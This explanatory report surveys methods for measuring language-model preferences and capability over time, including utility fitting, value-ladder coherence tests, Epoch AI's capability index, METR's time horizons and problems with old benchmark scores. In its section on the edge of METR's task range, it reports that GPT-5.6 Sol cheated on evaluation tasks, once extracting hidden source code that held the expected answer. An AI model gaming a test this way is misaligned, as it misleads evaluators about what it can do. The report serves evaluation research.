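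Imran and colleagues preferred a correlation to the average squared gap between expected and observed updates because the gap has a worse fault. A model that gives every word the same probability never updates, so its gap is always zero, a perfect score. They suspect that a measure of this kind explains why, in 2023, Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on other consistency checks. Both findings could be right, because a more confident model's updates can follow the evidence more closely while its errors grow in absolute size.

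The largest model in the study has about 15 billion weights, and none of the models had been post-trained, so the trend may not hold for the assistants people use. It is also unclear whether the probability a model assigns to a phrase is a belief it would act on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adapts the coefficient to games and applies it both to the probabilities a model states and to those a probe reads from its internal activity.

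The coefficient is weak evidence for Imran and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may be learning coherent internal models of the world. In effect, it compares the probabilities that a model gives to the same two sentences in either order. A model that has learned which phrases go together, regardless of order, will do well whether or not it has a world model.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

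In these studies, a model's preference is just its tendency to choose one outcome over another when asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They generally repeated each question ten times, then swapped the options and asked again.

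Swapping the options matters because models tend to favor particular letters. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. Mazeika and colleagues treat "always A" as an expression of indifference and count it as a 50–50 preference. As evidence, they predicted models' other choices much better when they averaged over both orders. A bias towards "A" that decides only close calls would produce the same pattern, but averaging is reasonable under either explanation.

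They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the outcome with the higher number tends to win. Since a model's choices vary, each outcome x gets a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², and

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and tested whether they predicted others.

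In this study, capability means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. More capable models were more decisive, meaning they chose the same outcome more reliably when a question was repeated or the order of its options changed. The utility functions also predicted their choices more accurately. More capable models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are cycles.

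The fall in cycles partly reflects the rise in decisiveness. Suppose two models both rank x above y above z, but one follows its ranking in 99% of choices and the other in 90%. Sampled choices from the first will form a cycle about 1% of the time, and from the second about 9%. Smaller models may therefore have preferences as orderly as those of larger models but express them less reliably.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions rather than A-or-B ones, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so over 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for an 8-billion-weight Llama. In larger models, the value of a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same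 when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or put the question after a long programming task, none of which changes the outcomes being ranked.

### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when outcomes are made better or worse. For example, if a model would rather make a person happy for ten minutes than save an alligator from death, it shouldn't switch to the alligator when the person would be even happier. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single property. One of the resulting seven-step ladders runs from "a faint flicker of contentment" through ordinary happiness to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

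After checks, 100 ladders remained. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking 20 times for each pair, ten in each order. That gives a model 3,000 curves, each showing how often it chose the seven versions of an outcome over one fixed statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the rule with two curves:

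| | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 (original) | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails only because it dips from 50% to 48%. *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the research lab MINT, shows a real failure by GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open Chinese model. As human happiness increased, the model's chance of choosing it over the alligator fell at the fourth version and again at the seventh.

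These are the shares of curves that passed, for the models tested both with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |

The average over all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the score did not rise steadily with size, since Mini beat the standard model in both conditions. However, three sizes from one developer are weak evidence for a general claim about scale. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that Mazeika and colleagues also tested, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the much newer GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Ajayi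 and colleagues suggest that this might make the small models more coherent.

Reasoning improved every GPT-5.4 model's score by 17 to 33 points. It helped Opus and Nemotron only slightly and made GLM-4.5 worse. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens, while the others could use 3,000, so the GPT-5.4 scores may not show how those models would perform with a higher limit.

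With reasoning on, models passed 89% of curves about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the religion figure comes from a single ladder and the personal freedom figure from three.

### How hard is the ladder test?

A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean getting about 92% of them right, and GPT-5.4 Nano's rise from 25.3% to 58.2% would mean improving from about 80% to 91% per step. All-or-nothing marking can make a smooth gain in arithmetic look like a jump in the same way.

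Ajayi and colleagues expected this objection and added more lenient measures. One fits the closest steadily rising or falling curve to each observed curve, and the fitted curves accounted for 93% of the variation on average. Another is the Jonckheere–Terpstra test for an upward trend, which was significant for 77% of curves.

They also held out a fifth of the pairs on each ladder and predicted the model's choices on them from the version's position on the ladder and the statement it was compared with. They scored the predictions by the chance that a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome got a higher predicted probability than one in which it did not. This score averaged 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the positions. Position significantly improved the predictions on about 95% of ladders. So models do respond to how good an outcome is, and many of their failures are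 local reversals in a preference that otherwise rises as the outcome improves.

Neither the closest-curve measure nor the held-out test checks the direction of the trend, so a model that steadily preferred the worse versions would do well on both. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 0.964 on the closest-curve measure but passed only 10.1% of curves, and Ajayi and colleagues say in an appendix that it has a strong trend in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, in which 87% of its curves showed a significant upward trend.

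The base model's low score could also come from how it was scored: its score was based on token probabilities, while the other models gave answers. Probabilities hardly ever tie exactly, so tiny dips would count as failures. MINT treats the low score as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many characters and that post-training selects among them. The difference in scoring makes that support much weaker.

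In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model would always rather save a child than give someone ten minutes of happiness, the win rate is zero for all seven versions. That is coherent, but it doesn't show how the model ranks the versions. Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate but also notably flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of them showed a significant rise, the lowest share of any configuration.

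Flat curves may also account for part of the gain from reasoning. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a significant rise fell for all three GPT-5.4 models, from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano, 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini and 77.2% to 66.3% for the standard model. This would happen if reasoning made the models more decisive, leaving more curves flat at 0% or 100%.

The 20 trials per pair also provide less information than 20 independent trials would. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token every time, so ten repeats of the same prompt should almost always give the same answer. Most win rates will then be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, where 50% means that the model chose the same letter in both orders. A fall from 100% to 50% makes the curve fail even if the model has only gone from a clear preference to near indifference. The near-identical repeats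 also make the result of the trend test look more certain than it is.

Using models to build the ladders creates further problems. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and also got the best score on them. GPT-5.5 audited 146 candidates by comparing versions two at a time, ranking all seven, and judging whether each step changed only the intended property. On the last check, 9 ladders were clean at every step, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed one of the other two checks, so some steps may change more than they should. For example, the top version on the happiness ladder adds involuntary laughter or tears, which might explain a drop there.

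When Ajayi and colleagues asked the tested models to compare versions from the same ladder directly, the models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. Most failures are therefore conflicts between a model's own choices, rather than disagreements with GPT-5.5's taste. The evidence for this is weaker for small models. GPT-5.4 with reasoning ordered 85 of the 100 ladders without a mistake, but Nano without reasoning did so for only 24, so some of Nano's failed curves may come from trouble telling neighbouring versions apart.

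### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices well and still fail when someone adds variations. Suppose the original list contains ten minutes of happiness and a rescued alligator, and the model chooses the happiness. A utility of 1.0 for the happiness and 0.8 for the alligator fits that choice. Now add a more intense happiness. The model prefers it to the ordinary kind but chooses the alligator over it. No numbers can fit all three choices, because they would have to satisfy

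U(intense) > U(ordinary) > U(alligator) > U(intense).

The first fit was accurate for the outcomes it covered, but it did not predict how the model would respond to the new one.

The figures from the two studies are also closer than they look. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order is enough to fail a curve. If every failed curve had only one such pair, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that fewer than 2% of pairs were in the wrong order. Many failed curves will have more, but frequent failures on ladders can still coexist with rare cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also drew their triples at random from 500 mostly unrelated outcomes. Many of those outcomes are far apart in value, so cycles are less likely than among close variations.

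MINT's slides describe any fall in a curve as a cycle, which is too strong. A model that chooses ordinary happiness over the alligator 84% of the time and intense happiness over the alligator 78% of the time still prefers both to the alligator. Mazeika and colleagues' own formula allows this kind of fall without a cycle. If the alligator has an average value of 0 and a variance of 0.5, ordinary happiness an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and intense happiness an average of 1.2 and a variance of 2, the formula produces those win rates, and the model prefers intense to ordinary happiness 55% of the time. Intense happiness loses to the alligator more often than ordinary happiness does only because its value is more variable. A stricter definition of a cycle would count only falls that cross 50%. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure based on such crossings but leave it out of their results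 tables.

They also go too far when they say, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, that it is easy to represent preferences with a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues' function has only 1,000 numbers, two for each of 500 outcomes, and those outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. It could not fit random answers to most of those pairs, let alone predict choices left out of the fitting. Its success is therefore evidence that larger models' choices among those outcomes share a common order.

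But the two studies tested different kinds of predictions. Mazeika and colleagues predicted new pairings of outcomes that were already in the fit. In their held-out test, Ajayi and colleagues predicted new pairings within a ladder whose other pairings were in the fit. A more direct test would fit a utility function to the original outcomes, then find cases where the function clearly ranks an original above an alternative. Testers could then count how often the model chooses that alternative over an improved version of the original. Small dips that don't change the model's choice would no longer count.

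Mazeika's group does not appear to have published a reply to the ladder results. The models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all the ladder results come from later ones, so the difference between the studies doesn't measure change over time. Running GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same ladders with the same settings would show whether the newer model's preferences are more consistent.

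Fitted preferences may also fail to predict how hard a model works. The LessWrong post *do llms have desires* reports that offering models an outcome with high fitted utility did not improve their performance. A commenter suggested that post-training may already push models to do their best whatever the reward, which would leave little room for an incentive to improve performance.

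## How are models of different years placed on one scale?

The simplest way to compare an old model with a new one is to give both the same test, but most tests of ability are useful only over a narrow range. Even the best model of March 2026 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so that test could barely have distinguished it from GPT-4. Older tests are often too easy for newer models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) expect OpenAI's o1 and o3 both to score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an early test of working out what a pronoun refers to, although o3 is the stronger model. Most benchmarks become too easy in this way within months or years of their release, and none gives middling scores to both GPT-4, from March 2023, and the models of late 2026.

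Researchers get round this in two main ways. Epoch AI links many short-range tests into one index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks that take people from a second to more than a day, and places each model by the length of task it can complete.

### Linking tests through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

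score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small increase in capability separates models that fail most of the questions from models that pass most of them.

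Here is an invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, whose difficulty is 0, so the model's capability is also 0. A bridging model takes both tests. It scores 88% on the easy one, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) = 0.88. It scores 12% on the hard one, and since σ(−2) = 0.12, that test's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's capability, at 4. A new model then scores 73% on the hard test. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, at 5.

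| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 4) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken, 2% expected | 0 |
| Bridging model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | not taken, 99% expected | 73% | 5 |

The old and new models have no test in common, but the scale places them 5 units apart and gives each an expected score on the test that only the other took.

The estimated gap between the old and new models depends on the bridging model. Suppose testers ran the bridging model on the hard test with a poor harness, and a good harness would have raised its score to 27%. The hard test's difficulty should then be 3 and the new model's capability 4. The new model and any others placed through the hard test would all be one unit too high. The gaps among those models would still be right, but the gap between the old and new models would be a quarter too large.

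Small errors in a score change the capability estimates most when the score is near the top or bottom of a test's range. If the bridging model should have scored 95% on the easy test instead of 88%, its capability would be 2.9, and the new model's would rise to 5.9. A seven-point error in the middle of the range, such as 50% instead of 57%, would move both by only 0.3.

With many bridging models, independent errors partly cancel out. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three scores or fewer. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that jointly best fit these scores. But errors with a common cause don't cancel, such as when testers give all the newer models better tools. Some of the scores came from outside sources that generally didn't use the same setup for every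 model.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60, o1's is 2.28 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

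### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit than a capability of 2.65, which doesn't show what GPT-5 can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a given success rate. It is not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

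METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them under broadly the same conditions as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's figure. Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each model:

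chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This has the same form as Epoch's equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for that model, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would fail about one in 30 tasks that take a person a minute and complete a third of those that take 16 hours.

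A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can have much higher or lower odds on individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

The next table gives selected 50% horizons. METR (2026) published the first five rows in January. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a March note by METR (2026), and its interval comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

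| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | no reliable upper limit |

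The January values for recent models are somewhat too high. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which unintentionally made every curve slightly too shallow. For a model near the top of the task range, a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

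The intervals are wide. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet is obviously better. The objection is partly fair, but the intervals mostly show how much a horizon would change with a different selection of tasks, and a harder selection would lower both models' horizons together. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) therefore says the difference between two models is a bit less uncertain than either model's horizon. It still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous leader.

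### At the edge of the task range

METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR has human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near the upper end of the tested task lengths, a model's estimated horizon depends as much on the shape of the fitted curve as on the model's performance. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled,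 to over two hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
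|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | none given |

The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The first row assumes Sol could not do any task on which it cheated, and the last credits it with work it may not have done. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

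The public series of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

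### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve f:

ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = capability − β × f(log of human time).

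The data determine the shape of f, which must never decrease. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. The new curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its horizon. Suppose difficulty is 1.0 for a two-minute task and 1.2 for a 30-minute task, and after that rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in length. A model that improves from 1.0 to 1.2 increases its horizon 15-fold, from two minutes to 30. Another improvement of 0.2 raises the horizon only to about 48 minutes. Someone looking at the horizons would see a breakthrough followed by a slowdown, although capability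 improved by the same amount each time.

Part of the 17-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in this flat stretch. But the finding doesn't overturn METR's overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying capabilities from their own fit, suitably rescaled, their chart was almost identical to METR's. METR seems to have measured capability quite well but translated it into minutes less accurately. The translation for longer tasks is still unknown, because f could have another flat or steep stretch beyond the tasks that exist today.

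The two scales also agree fairly well with each other. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had tested to find a formula for converting capability into a horizon, and checked it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Differences in capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, close to the 3 hours 34 minutes in METR's January table. An annual capability gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

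### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% from October 2024. In a further analysis using four measures, Epoch AI links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

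The evidence from the index alone is weaker than the 90% suggests. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that could meet at any date. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they were looking for. They also tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Because the lines can meet at any date, ordinary variation will often look like an acceleration. The similar change in METR's horizons makes a false alarm less likely, though many of the same models appear on both scales.

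The apparent size of the acceleration also depends on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The 89-day figure predates the March correction, which reduced recent horizons most. Opus 4.6 is above the earlier trend line, but its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee cautions that the latest acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

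A newer claim concerns only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its main result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's own index of benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, but called that figure very uncertain.

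Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details could help others go faster. In his reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work.

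Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark curves exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. He cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the length of research tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His evidence is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a forecast of how models will do in office work, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But his evidence doesn't show that the acceleration on well-defined tasks is unreal.

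### Why a single number can hide a new ability

If progress did double in speed in 2024, an index of this kind would show only that models were moving faster along the same line. The equation describes every difference between two models as more or less of one quantity, so it cannot represent a new kind of ability.

The index also averages across tests. Suppose a model scores near 50% on 20 tests, each with a slope of 1. One successor gains 50 percentage points on a single test, because it can now do something the old model couldn't, and nothing on the other 19. Another gains 2.5 points on every test. In both cases the best-fitting capability rises by about 0.1, which is about two months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

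A time horizon is also an average, taken over the tasks in METR's set. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model that suddenly learned to read screens could get much better at visual tasks while its software horizon stayed the same.

A steep climb on one benchmark is also not enough to show a break in the underlying trend. On a test with a slope of 6, a model half a unit below the difficulty scores about 5%, and one half a unit above it scores 95%. On a test with a slope of 1, the same gain raises the score only from 38% to 62%. At a steady 0.55 units a year, either change would take a little under two years. The rise on the steeper test would look like emergence on a graph, even though the index predicts it.

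### Scores that the index does not predict

A large residual is a better sign of a new ability. The residual is the difference between a model's actual score on a test and the score that its overall capability predicts. The first successor above would have a residual of more than 47 points on the improved test, while the second would have residuals of about zero on every test.

The index predicts most scores reasonably well. Ho and colleagues report that, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take these differences as weak evidence that the companies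 optimise for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second dimension in much the same data and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. None of these differences suggests that a model has an ability other models lack altogether.

METR came across something closer to a new ability in its March analysis. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR used only its private tasks, a much larger drop than for other models. The reason was a handful of public tasks on which it far outperformed Opus 4.5:

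| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits data, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Getting an existing model to solve more programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| A small study of how performance scales | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding layer | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Most of these involve optimising a result, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own evaluations, so the model may really have improved at this type of work. METR suspects that the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon estimate. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need to run both models with the same harness on new optimisation tasks that neither has seen.

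Some large residuals will also occur by chance. With 1,324 scores and normally distributed errors, about 60 would lie more than two standard deviations from the prediction, and three or four would lie more than three away. A single surprising score is therefore a reason to run a second test of the same skill with different questions. If the model does unexpectedly well on that test too, and smaller models from the same family don't, a new ability becomes a more plausible explanation than luck or a leaked test.

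Refitting the index can also hide a new ability. If all the newest models gain an ability at once and Epoch refits the index with their scores, the new fit can give the test of that ability a steeper slope. The residuals then shrink, and the new ability looks like ordinary progress on a steep test. To avoid this, researchers would have to fix the test's difficulty and slope before the new models arrive, and estimate each new model's capability only from its scores on other tests.

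But if every earlier model failed a test, those fixed values would be little more than guesses. Scores near zero show that a test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first model to do well on such a test would have a large residual even if it had improved only at the usual rate. Residuals are most trustworthy on tests where several earlier models had middling scores, but earlier models scored no better than chance on the abilities that people called emergent in 2022.

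## What goes wrong when new scores are set against old ones?

Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizons and most graphs of AI progress depend on scores that testers recorded when each model was current. An old score may come from an earlier version of the questions, a stricter grader or a weaker harness, and testers often can't repeat the measurement to check.

### Models that nobody can run again

Researchers can check an old score by running the old model again, but companies withdraw commercial models after a few years or less. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that biomedical researchers used most. In 41.6% of 8,931 mentions in paper abstracts, the model had already been retired by the time of publication or was due to be retired within two years. OpenAI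 retired GPT-3 in January 2024, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4's retirement for October 2026 and GPT-5's for December. If METR builds longer tasks, it will need the companies' help to test these models on them.

A model can also change while keeping its name. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that companies may update the weights or redirect requests without telling anyone. Afridi and colleagues count GPT-5's router and tools as part of the system, and these can change too, so two scores from different months may come from somewhat different systems.

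Open-weight models are a partial remedy, because anyone can keep a copy of the files. But many researchers use them through a hosting company. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models this way, and the host withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Someone could still run the withdrawn models on their own machines, although few people have the hardware for the largest model in the study, which has 675 billion weights. Testing an open model also can't show what GPT-4 could do.

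Missing settings, as well as withdrawn models, can make old results hard to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that only five of 69 studies that used commercial models were suitable for a reproduction attempt, and none of the five reproduced fully. Only 29 of the 85 articles in its wider sample gave the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words.

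### Floors and ceilings

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.2% when the test came out in 2021 to 94.8% by early 2025. The gain was clearly large, but scores so close to the ends of the scale are a poor measure of its size.

A score of zero or 100% on a small test leaves a model's true success rate uncertain. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, has 43 problems. A model with a 6.7% chance of solving each one would still have a 5% chance of solving none. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a success rate of 6% or 0.01%, and a newer model's improvement would look very different depending on which was the older model's true rate. By the same arithmetic, a model with a perfect score could have a true success rate of only 93%.

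Once a test becomes too easy, developers may stop reporting scores on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a shorter version of MATH. Developers may have other reasons for omitting a test, such as cost or marketing. Whatever the reason, new models often lack scores on the tests that have the best records for old models.

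### Leaked answers and faulty questions

The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified checks each software repair with hidden tests. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit, which covered these problems because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs.

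At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. One task was to improve the handling of Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include.

OpenAI looked only at problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If a model could pass those only by having seen the answers, the highest score a model could get without having seen them would be about 84%, not far above what the leading model had already reached.

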